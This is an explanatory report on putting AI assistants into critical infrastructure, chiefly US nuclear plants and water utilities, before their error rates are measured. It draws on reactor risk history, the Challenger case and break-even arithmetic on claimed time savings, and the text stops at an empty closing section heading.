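# Putting AI into critical infrastructure before its reliability is shown: how it happens, what can go wrong, and what proof to require first

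## Why essential services normally demand proof before use

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport and emergency services. The organisations that run these systems are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to them, often to save time or money, and sometimes before anyone has shown how reliable it is. Engineers in these fields have traditionally gathered evidence that a system is reliable before putting it into service.

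The US Congress defined critical infrastructure in law in 2001. Under that definition, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system counts if losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The electricity grid meets that test, as do the treatment works and mains that supply a city's drinking water.

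These services use operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office systems such as email and billing. Examples include the relay that opens a circuit breaker when the current surges in a power network and the controller that sets how much chlorine goes into a water supply. According to NIST, the US standards institute, operational technology can be found in every kind of critical infrastructure. It differs from office systems mostly in how serious its errors can be and how soon they take effect. A wrong chlorine dose may reach the taps before anyone notices it, whereas a wrong invoice can be corrected the next month.

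In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) observed that organisations increasingly put AI into operational technology for efficiency, resilience and effectiveness, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports. Nine agencies from seven countries (the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) had published joint guidance on this practice on 3 December 2025. The guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is for infrastructure owners and operators. It is voluntary and does not override existing law.

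### Three kinds of AI

Operators have used statistical and machine-learning models for years to forecast demand and predict which machine will break next. A statistical model fits a formula to past records, such as electricity demand against temperature, and uses it to make forecasts. A machine-learning model does a similar job with less of the formula specified in advance, so it can pick up relationships too complex for a straight line. The output is narrow, usually a number or a warning, and events eventually show whether it was right. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail within 30 days, and the maintenance crew leaves the bearing in place, they will know within 30 days whether the prediction was correct.

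A large language model is an AI model that is trained on text and answers a prompt by generating likely continuations. It produces open-ended prose, such as a summary of an incident log, a draft work order or an answer to a question about a manual. No later event automatically shows whether that output was right or wrong.

An AI agent takes actions through software tools as well as producing text, and many agents use a language model to choose the next step. An agent could reorder a spare part rather than describe how to do it, as a language model would, and with the right permissions it could change a setting on a machine. CISA and its partners advise particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

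CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction between old and new in its report on a workshop about AI in infrastructure. Tools for prediction and for spotting anomalies have a long record in infrastructure. Generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) arrived later, followed more recently by agents.

The agencies that issued the December 2025 guidance also classify AI by where it is used on an industrial site. They use the Purdue Model, a standard diagram that divides a site into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0, through local controllers and control-room screens, up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. That distance from the machinery lowers the risk somewhat, but less than the diagram suggests, because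 a person can read a language model's answer in the office and adjust a valve based on it.

### Why a false answer can read like a true one

In a hypothetical case, a water utility gives its operators a language-model assistant that answers questions from equipment manuals. An operator asks for a pump's maximum pressure. That pump's manual lists 6 bar, but the manual for a related pump lists 8.

The assistant composes its reply one fragment of text at a time. The model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, the software selects one, and the process repeats. A sentence of the form "the maximum operating pressure is so many bar" is easy to generate because many manuals contain one like it. The figure is harder to get right, but it comes from the same process, as a likely continuation of the text so far. Supplying the right manual with the question makes the right figure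 more likely but does not guarantee it. A reply with the wrong figure has the same grammar, units and assured tone as a reply with the right one.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement or piece of data produced by an AI model. Operators have long experience with instruments that fail, but they can often spot a failed gauge because it sticks, drops to zero or disagrees with the gauge beside it. A false sentence that reads fluently has no such warning signs. How often a model hallucinates depends on the model and the task, and somebody has to measure it.

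The same mechanism explains why one question can get several answers. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into the selection, so the software does not always pick the most probable fragment. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 70% and "8" a probability of 25%, with other figures sharing the rest. On average, seven in ten operators would read 6 bar and one in four would read 8. If ten operators asked separately, the chance that all of them would read 6 is 0.7 to the tenth power, or just under 3%.

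Engineers can turn the randomness down, which makes the answers more repeatable but no more accurate. If a wrong figure is the most likely answer, the model will then give it nearly every time. Rewording the question can also change how likely each answer is. A tester who asks once and gets the right answer has therefore learned little about how the model will answer the next operator's question.

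*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on trustworthy AI in infrastructure, lists deterministic behaviour among the sector's stringent requirements, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The agencies' December 2025 guidance goes further, stating that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

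### Safety, reliability, security and efficiency

People who argue for or against an AI system often use these four words interchangeably, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence of another. To illustrate the differences, suppose the invented assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, 2% of them wrong, and each answer saves an operator 6 minutes.

Reliability is the probability, per use or per hour, that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The assistant's reliability is 98% per answer, so it gives 200 wrong answers a month.

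Safety concerns physical harm to people, property or the environment. The 98% figure does not show whether the assistant is safe, because that depends on which answers are wrong and what people do with them. One wrong answer about a chlorine dose might hurt someone, while two hundred wrong answers about form numbers would not. Engineers call a task a safety function if its failure can lead to physical harm, whether a machine, a person or a document does the task. An assistant that only answers questions can therefore end up performing a safety function without anyone having decided that it should. A system can also be unreliable but safe, such as a railway signal that turns red at every small fault.

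Efficiency gains are real and fairly easy to measure, which may be why they tend to crowd out other measures. CISA and its partners offer a fictional assessment of an AI tool that is supposed to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. The success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The agencies also ask for "reliable predictive failure detection" and rare false alarms, but give no figure for how many failures the tool may miss. The one risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example is only an illustration, but an operator who met all three targets would still not know how often the tool fails to warn of a breakdown.

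Security protects against people who interfere on purpose. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, many of them through devices with default passwords or none. An AI assistant that gives the wrong pressure when no one has broken into the network is a separate problem that better passwords will not fix.

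### Evidence before service

Traditionally, whoever wants to put a system into service must prove that it is safe enough. Engineers first identify the hazards, meaning the ways the system could hurt people. Someone with the authority to do so then sets a tolerable failure rate. Before the system goes into service, its builders produce evidence that it will stay within that rate, and other people check the evidence. Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In many industries, the builders must also present the evidence as a structured argument, called a safety case.

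The modern mathematics of the second and third steps was developed in nuclear power, but the industry's early regulators relied on careful design and expert judgment. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes their approach in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). These regulators, at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), picked a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, insisted on generous margins, and placed independent barriers one behind another, an approach known as defence in depth.

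When officials asked how likely a serious reactor accident was, the estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the chance of the worst accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. In the mid-1960s a contractor with very little operating data estimated one major accident in 500 years of operation. A second estimate from the same period ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless, and the commission did not publish them.

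In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed him, was uneasy: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, some 70 person-years of work and about four million dollars.

Rasmussen's team had to estimate the meltdown rate from the failure rates of the parts, because the operating record was too short to estimate it by counting accidents. About 50 plants were running, and reactors of the relevant type had accumulated some 200 years of commercial operation without melting any fuel. This was weak evidence of safety, because even if the true rate had been as bad as one meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of no meltdowns in 200 reactor-years would have been about four in five.

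They combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a safety system that does not start, and works back to the combinations of broken components and human mistakes that could cause it.

Suppose a pumping station loses mains power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the generators fail independently, both will fail in one power cut in 10,000, so the station will stop pumping about once in 100,000 years. But if both draw on the same fuel tank, and bad fuel stops them both in one power cut in 1,000, that alone will stop the station about once in 10,000 years. An analyst who left out the shared tank would underestimate how often the station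 stops by a factor of about ten. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure.

For a real reactor the team's estimate was about one core meltdown in 20,000 years of operation, or a chance of one in 200 each year across the 100 reactors that the industry expected to have by about 1980. According to Wellock, the AEC's leaders had been counting on the customary one in a million. The result was fifty times worse. The main contributors to the risk also surprised people, because they were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, where regulators had concentrated on dramatic pipe breaks. (In the other direction, the team expected a typical meltdown to do far less harm than earlier studies had suggested.)

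Critics attacked the study fiercely, and some of their objections were fair. The NRC later conceded that the peer review had been inadequate and withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, which had compared these uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Guerra and Khlaaf point to uncertain equipment data and missing causes of accidents. They list earthquakes among the omissions, although Rasmussen's team claimed to have analysed them. The method regained credibility after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which resulted from weaknesses the study had identified. It is now called probabilistic risk assessment, and regulators in many countries use it.

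Even a good estimate of risk doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and Rasmussen's team declined to make that judgment because they thought a broader part of society should. Their estimate also came late, when dozens of reactors were already running. An advocate of early AI adoption could fairly cite that as a precedent, although there was qualitative evidence of safety before those reactors entered service. They had containment buildings and backup cooling, and their designers had to show that they could survive a list of accidents. When somebody finally calculated the risk, the experts' confident guess turned out to be far too optimistic.

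To include an AI system in a fault tree, engineers need the same information they need for any other component, which is how often it fails at its task and what else will fail at the same time. Pumps and valves have maintenance records that supply at least a first estimate. A newly installed language model usually has no such record for the plant's own questions, and a new version may behave differently from the old one. CISA and its partners therefore ask operators to begin on test equipment, and to move an AI system into live operation only after sufficient testing elsewhere. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing. When the NSA (2025) announced the guidance, it summarized one recommendation as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. An operator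 who has no failure rate for the system cannot estimate those risks to compare them with the benefits.

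## How to recognise adoption that runs ahead of the evidence

Operators usually start an unproven AI system on paperwork, where a mistake seems minor, and add other jobs as people get used to the system. Each addition can look reasonable next to the one before it, but after a few years the system may be doing work for which nobody has measured its reliability.

Adoption that runs ahead of the evidence tends to go through five steps. The table shows the invented water utility from the previous section taking its manual-reading assistant through all of them. The last column lists what an engineer would expect to see before the utility goes ahead.

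| Step | At the invented utility | Evidence to expect first |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot on a clerical task | Operators at one site use the assistant to look things up in pump manuals | A count of wrong and missing answers to the site's own questions |
| A published saving in hours | The utility reports that it saves 1,000 hours a month | The error count beside the hours, with checking time subtracted |
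| Wider rollout | Four more sites, with different pumps, get the assistant | A fresh count at those sites |
| Dependence | Two people who knew the manuals retire, and the utility leaves their posts empty | A timed drill in which staff find answers without the assistant |
| More authority | The assistant proposes pump settings for an operator to approve | Tests on the new task, and an outsider's review of what a wrong setting could do |

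A careful operator may go through the same five steps, since it makes sense to start with a low-risk task. The warning sign is that the use keeps growing without new evidence to support it. An error rate the utility measured on manual lookups in the first month cannot support a decision about pump settings two years later.

US nuclear plants went through much of this sequence between 2024 and 2026. They are a hard test of the idea because few industries are more used to requiring proof.

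### Diablo Canyon's search assistant

In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs California's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, announced a deal with Atomic Canyon, a local start-up. PG&E called the deployment the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. According to Tech Brew (2024), the AI was for office work, mainly retrieving documents.

According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, the plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages for staff to search, and a problem with a single valve once led to a six-month investigation that took staff away from their usual work. After California decided in 2022 to keep the plant open, staff also had to quickly assemble a licence application of about 3,000 pages.

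Atomic Canyon's software, Neutron Enterprise, uses a search model that turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with a worker's question and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model can then summarise those passages, a combination engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The company trained its search models on about 53 million pages of NRC records because commercial models had handled nuclear jargon poorly.

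Errors can enter during the search or the summary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the search finds the right passage 95 times in 100 and the language model summarises a right passage correctly 98 times in 100. About 93 answers in 100 will then be right, so a test of the search alone would overstate the assistant's accuracy. Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, Richard Klafter, told Oak Ridge that language models hallucinate when fed the wrong content, which is why the company built the search model first.

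Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, said that staff "probably" spend 15,000 hours a year searching and that the assistant would cut this sharply, as The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* reports. Fifteen thousand hours is the work of seven or eight full-time employees. But it is an estimate of the time spent searching, so the assistant could save at most that much, and the actual saving is unknown. PG&E's stated aim was to cut search times from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. Zawalick later told Oak Ridge that productivity had risen "in certain areas" and that the return on the time invested was very high, but gave no numbers for either.

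In September 2024, two months before the deal, Atomic Canyon announced that it had finished testing its search models, and it made them open-source, so outsiders can test them too. But neither Oak Ridge nor The Markup reports how often the assistant misses a relevant document or misstates one. The industry also had no agreed way to measure these errors. An NRC-sponsored study found in October 2024 that no practical AI standards existed to fill the gaps in nuclear regulation. In September 2025, Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* carried a notice that nuclear AI still lacked standard benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) for quality and reliability. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory had just agreed to build one.

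PG&E was cautious in other ways. It installed the software on its own hardware, without a cloud connection, and let the first users search only public regulatory records. It planned to add the plant's internal documents in the third quarter of 2025. A wrong summary could not alter the source document, which the worker would still read. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, argued that the tool carried little risk, because a worker who did not find what they needed could search the old way.

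That argument works when the worker knows the search has failed. If four old reports describe the same valve fault and the assistant returns three of them, the worker sees three useful reports and has no reason to look for a fourth. Citations don't help here, because they only let a reader check what the assistant has included.

In 2025 The Markup asked California lawmakers and outside experts about the AI assistant at PG&E's nuclear plant. Most of the lawmakers approved of the assistant as it stood, but several wanted limits on what might come next. Scott Wiener, a state senator, said government needed more capacity to set standards for AI in places like nuclear plants. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the State Assembly, said she had many unanswered questions about safety and oversight. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society accepted that AI could make a narrow document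 search more efficient, but she didn't "really trust" that PG&E would stop there.

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which the state appoints, learned of the deal from the press and reviewed the assistant only after the contract existed. Its representative made two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, and the committee concluded that it had no safety concerns. Most of the planned rollout had not yet happened, so the finding applies to the assistant as it was then, a search tool for public records.

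### From one plant to the whole fleet

On 18 August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that a second assistant, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), was available across the North American nuclear fleet. The company had built it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One part of NIVA uses industry documents to answer plain-language questions. The other searches reports of what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong at other plants, known as operating experience. The answers cite the source records.

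Atomic Canyon and its partners had piloted both parts for six months. In March, while the pilot was still running, Austin (2026) presented *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* at an NRC symposium. Its timetable had the pilot ending in the first half of the year and full deployment following in the second or third quarter. The pilot would settle, among other things, how much the full version would cost. The milestones cover documentation, training and security, but do not include an accuracy level that NIVA had to reach. Planning a launch before a pilot ends can be reasonable if a bad result would stop the launch, but someone has to write down in advance what would count as a bad result.

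Atomic Canyon's launch announcement says that users "have already started to see benefits" but gives no error rate. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* gives none either, though it quotes the company as saying that NIVA moves nuclear AI "from pilot testing into everyday operational use". The partners may well have unpublished test results. Austin lists eight organisations on the oversight committee, five of them plant operators. He also marked every screenshot in his slides "unverified output", which suggests that the project team knew an answer could be wrong. But people outside the industry can judge the system only by the length of the pilot and the reputation of the participants.

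By October 2026, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations, and most had accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). This is less alarming than it sounds, because "operations" here includes the paperwork of running a plant. *Spectrum* stresses that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn "don't go anywhere near power plant operations" in the narrower sense. Their output goes to people, and they have no connection to the controls. The acceptances also give little indication of how many workers use the tool, or for what.

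A shared assistant brings a risk that a single plant's assistant does not. When each plant searches its own files in its own way, a bad search affects only that plant. NIVA's users search the same industry documents with the same models. If the models rank an important report on pump failures too low, engineers at dozens of plants could miss it for the same reason. That would be a common-cause failure, the kind of shared fault that badly undermined early estimates of reactor safety. Comparing answers between plants would not reveal it, because the answers would agree.

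### Whether staff come to depend on it

Companies announce when they roll out a tool but seldom disclose that their staff can no longer manage without it, so outsiders have to infer this dependence from staffing and training.

The pressure towards dependence is strong in nuclear power. *Spectrum* describes a skilled workforce that is shrinking while its reactors age and demand for electricity grows. Lauderdale told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that AI is meant to help workers do more, never to replace them. In Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, Richard Vilim, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, gave a different reason for using a plant-monitoring tool. If a machine takes over some lower-level tasks, he said, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her". Both men could be right. Nobody would lose a job to the machine, but in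 ten years there might be no one left who remembers where old records, such as the 1988 valve reports, are filed.

Lauderdale's reassurance that staff can go back to the old way of searching would then be out of date. A plant can easily check this by switching the assistant off for a day and timing how long staff take to find a set of known documents. Neither Atomic Canyon nor World Nuclear News mentions such a drill in connection with NIVA's launch. But nobody has reported a plant losing this ability, and two years is a short time in which to lose it.

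### Proposals to give AI more authority

Jordan Tyman, the manager overseeing the AI project at Diablo Canyon, told Oak Ridge that the next step was to use the search tool to develop procedures, training and assessments. Writing procedures is different work from finding them. A procedure may tell a worker which valve to close first, so if it contains an error, a worker who follows it exactly can operate the equipment incorrectly.

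Some of the nuclear industry's assurances are narrower than they sound. In 2024, Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* reported that AI systems would keep a human overseer for the foreseeable future and would not serve safety-related functions. In nuclear regulation, "safety-related" is a formal label for equipment that must work during and after certain accidents. An assistant that helps draft a maintenance procedure can fall outside that label and still perform a safety function.

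NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant goes further in the same direction. Austin says it is meant to produce "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". Nuclear Engineering International describes a move from finding documents to diagnosing faults in physical equipment alongside plant engineers. The partners plan to gather some evidence first. Atomic Canyon intends to test the assistant's diagnoses in real plants, through a restricted pilot with utilities, before a general release. The March 2026 timetable put the troubleshooting module in the second quarter, but in August the company was still aiming to start the pilot later in the year. The delay may reflect caution or ordinary software trouble, but either way the riskier function was not released with the search tools.

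Rian Bahran, the US Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, proposed something much more ambitious at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna on 3 December 2025. His slides included a forecast of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. He described software that would maintain a digital twin of a plant (a computer model updated with live data), detect small deviations early and recommend responses.

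It is hard to tell how radical the slide was because its figure has no clear unit. It could be a share of decisions, control actions or working hours, and each would describe a very different plant. Automatic systems already do much of the moment-to-moment work in a reactor. Bahran also said that people would stay "in the loop", though he was talking about AI tools for designing reactors. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the slide literally and called the ambition unheard of in safety-critical systems, which normally stress meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who was in the audience, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents and that people would lose the know-how to step in. 404 Media's account of the talk includes no test results for AI in a control role.

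Two months later Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA announced that they would work together on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The Energy Department's wider programme aims to deploy reactors at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. The laboratory intends to check its AI models against real data from its own facilities. A laboratory demonstration is a far better place than a commercial plant to find out whether AI can run a reactor. But the project will need a target failure rate as definite as its targets for time and money to judge whether the attempt has succeeded.

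Atomic Canyon's position is far from Bahran's. Lauderdale told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". The reporter noted the "right now", and Lauderdale said his company would take on other "non-risky activities" one by one as trust grew. He has since gone further and opposed letting AI make decisions about plant operations in either the short or the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the *Spectrum* report. His statements are good evidence of what the company intends, but not of how often the assistant is wrong.

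Bahran showed his slide eight months before NIVA reached the fleet, and he works for a government department that had its own plans for AI. The idea of letting AI run a reactor therefore didn't grow out of the use of clerical assistants. Kneese's prediction has come partly true, since the industry's search tools are moving towards diagnosis and procedures, but nothing on the record shows them moving towards the controls.

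### Nuclear projects that started elsewhere

The table sets out three other nuclear projects that have taken different approaches. It draws on Nuclear Engineering International (2026), Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* and Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026).

| Project | Benefit claimed | Evidence or safeguard reported | Status |
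|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclearn's AtomAssist at NuScale, a designer of small reactors | Up to 80% less time spent searching for information | Answers that staff can trace to a source | Deployment announced August 2026 |
| Argonne's fault-diagnosis assistant | Diagnoses faults and explains them to operators | Found a faulty sensor at a test facility for reactor components | Tested outside a power plant |
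| University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory's model of heat flow in nuclear fuel | Fewer slow, costly experiments | The language model may only run established methods and trusted software | Research under way, October 2026 |

Argonne is the clearest case of testing before use. Its engineers ran the assistant at a facility that tests components for sodium-cooled reactors, where a wrong diagnosis could not affect anyone's electricity supply. They claimed the result showed that the assistant could be trusted in complex systems, but the result they reported covers only one sensor. An assistant that got half of its diagnoses right would pass a single test half the time. The facility was the right place to begin, but a convincing result would need tests on many more faults, including some the engineers had not anticipated, and on some cases with no fault.

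The researchers in Wyoming limit the task instead. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, says the language model will pass data between existing physics programs and catch common errors, but will not invent any physics. This narrower role makes its mistakes easier to find. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI every day, told Cowboy State Daily that it gets an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that the expert remains responsible for the rest. He was describing how much work AI saves him, including when he drafts safety documents. The range can't be used as an error rate, because the expert can't tell from it which parts of a draft need the remaining 10 to 30% of the work.

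### Vaughan and the acceptance of small deviations

The best-known explanation of how careful organisations drift into danger comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber rings meant to seal it.

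Engineers knew for years before the Challenger accident that the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters could be damaged. The design allowed for no damage, but after a flight in 1981 they found that gas had eroded one ring. They studied the erosion, concluded that the seal had enough margin to tolerate it, and accepted the risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they used the earlier decision as the standard for the next one. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews and wrote down their reasons, and each successful flight made the previous judgment look sounder than it was.

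Some of this resembles what has happened in nuclear power. Each uneventful stage of an AI rollout makes the next one easier to approve, and Lauderdale openly assumes this in planning to add activities "as we gain more trust". Vaughan also stressed that schedules and money shaped what NASA's engineers came to regard as normal. Guerra and Khlaaf see a similar pressure today. They warn that AI companies' investments in the nuclear firms that will power their data centres may create conflicts of interest and weaken the safety culture of plant operators. NVIDIA's processors run the software at Diablo Canyon, and the company has also invested in Atomic Canyon and is a partner in PROMETHEUS.

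But the nuclear case lacks the central part of Vaughan's account. NASA had a stated limit, physical evidence that the rings had exceeded it, and a series of documented decisions to accept the damage. The public record on nuclear assistants includes no error limit and no series of accepted errors, so nobody can say that the industry has been normalising errors. Showing that would take something like a log of plant staff recording wrong answers, judging them tolerable and then extending the assistant to more important work. PG&E also published its plan for the Diablo Canyon rollout in advance, whereas the shuttle engineers gradually accepted one exception after another.

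Errors are harder for the plants to detect than they were for NASA. After a flight, NASA's engineers could recover the boosters from the sea, take the joints apart and measure the damage. A wrong answer from a document assistant leaves no such trace unless someone compares it with the source and writes down the result, so an organisation that doesn't make these checks can accept errors for a long time without knowing it.

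### Utilities and the internet

Utilities began gradually connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that the same thing is happening with AI, with higher stakes, and that the remedies it proposes will become much harder to apply once AI is part of how the services run.

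The comparison explains how an organisation can run into trouble without ever seeing a warning, which Vaughan's account does not. A utility that put a pump controller online in 1998 so that an engineer could check it from home got the benefit the same week. The harm depended on attackers who might not appear for twenty years. By then the utility had built its staffing around remote access and could not easily disconnect the controller. The recent attacks on US water systems show how long a decision made for convenience can stay dangerous. On that view, two years without trouble from AI assistants in nuclear plants are weak evidence that the assistants are safe.

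The nuclear assistants differ from the internet connections of the 1990s in two ways. First, PG&E kept Neutron Enterprise off the cloud, so the plant did not open that kind of connection, and an outsider gains no route to the reactor's controls through it. Second, internet connections became dangerous because people set out to exploit them, while a language model can give a wrong answer without any attacker. This second difference makes the assistants easier to judge before installation. A plant can put a few thousand of its own questions to an assistant this month and count the mistakes, whereas nobody in 1998 could have measured how many attackers there would be in 2026.

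## Testing the efficiency claim, and the case for going early

The public learned how many hours staff at Diablo Canyon spend searching for documents, but not how often the assistant gets something wrong. An operator needs both figures to judge whether the saving outweighs the harm from errors that nobody catches.

### The break-even sum

The invented water utility's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and saves 6 minutes on each. The utility pays its operators $60 an hour, so it saves $6 an answer, or $60,000 a month.

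Of the assistant's answers, 2% are wrong, and staff catch four out of five of those. The rest, 0.4% of all answers or 40 a month, are escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that pass every check and that somebody acts on. Dividing the monthly saving of $60,000 by 40 gives $1,500, so the assistant saves the utility money only if an escaped error costs it less than $1,500 on average.

The same calculation works for any tool of this kind. Dividing the saving per use by the share of uses that end in an escaped error gives the average cost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. Here that is $6 divided by 0.004, or $1,500. A wrong part number might cost $200 in wasted postage and a second van trip, so the utility could afford many errors like that, but far fewer that damage a pump.

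### Where the hours come from

The time a tool saves is how long a job takes without it, called the baseline, minus how long the job takes with it. Published claims often omit the baseline.

More than 30,000 workers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) took part in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. In October 2025 the British government announced in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* that Copilot could save NHS workers 43 minutes each a day. In June 2026 NHS England cited the same figure in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, which announced Copilot for 505,000 staff. They would use it for tasks such as drafting patient letters and helping with hospital discharges.

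The government's announcement gives no baseline. Participants estimated their own savings, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings*. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reports that nobody has independently verified the figure or published the method behind it.

Some of the supporting numbers look like multiplied estimates rather than measurements. The government said Copilot could save 83,333 hours of note-taking a month across about a million online meetings, which is five minutes a meeting. It also said a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, and based its estimate of the money saved on 100,000 users. If the hours refer to the same 100,000 people, each would save four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day.

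Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, citing a freedom-of-information story in the magazine *Private Eye*, says the 43 minutes came from 86 case studies that the participating organisations had nominated. It says Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot installations, wrote the report, which also gave a figure of four hours a month. This account is second-hand, but the lower figure matches the government's own arithmetic.

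Trials with better designs have found smaller savings. The UK tax authority, HMRC, assigned 3,000 Copilot licences at random and adjusted its estimate for uneven use and for who answered the survey. It found a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. At the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 3,549 people tried Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025. DWP (2026) surveyed both users and a comparison group, and found a saving of 19 minutes a day. The trial left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*), so it provides little evidence about work with the public. Both departments still relied on what staff reported.

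If the invented utility's 6-minute saving were overstated by the same ratio, 43 to 12, the true saving would be about 1 minute 40 seconds per answer. The break-even cost of an escaped error would fall from $1,500 to roughly $420.

A measured baseline can also mislead. NHS England claimed that AI triage, which sorts patients' requests by urgency, had cut the number of people queuing on the phone at a Sussex doctors' practice by 29%. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* quotes the press office as saying that an internal evaluation compared December to April before the change with the same months a year later. Matching the season was sensible, but an extra receptionist or a milder winter could also have shortened the queue, and without a comparison practice the evaluation cannot show what did. Trust the Evidence could not obtain the evaluation, and says that the regulator upheld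 its complaint about the missing evidence.

### Checking time and discarded answers

A worker who gets a draft in 10 minutes instead of 30 saves 20 minutes only if she can use it. If she throws it away and starts again, she loses 10 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counted losses like these. The department gave 1,000 staff Copilot for three months and asked them to keep a diary for a week, noting how long each task took and how long it would have taken without the tool. The analysts subtracted time spent on output that went unused and on tasks done only because Copilot was there. They found small savings on most kinds of work, with the largest on written tasks, but scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot.

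The evaluation has weaknesses. Only 32% of participants returned a diary, and they guessed how long tasks would have taken without Copilot. The researchers also watched 11 people do tasks, six with Copilot and five without, which is too few to support firm conclusions. But another organisation could copy the rule for discarded work with very little effort.

Suppose the invented utility's 6-minute saving doesn't include checking, and operators spend 2 minutes comparing each answer with the manual. The saving drops to 4 minutes, or $40,000 a month. The operators also catch 160 wrong answers a month, and if each takes 15 minutes to fix, that costs another $2,400. The remaining $37,600 is still a good return, but for the utility to come out ahead, an escaped error now has to cost less than $940 on average, down from $1,500. If the utility tries to recover the $20,000 by telling operators to check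 less, more errors will get through.

### Whether the service gets any better

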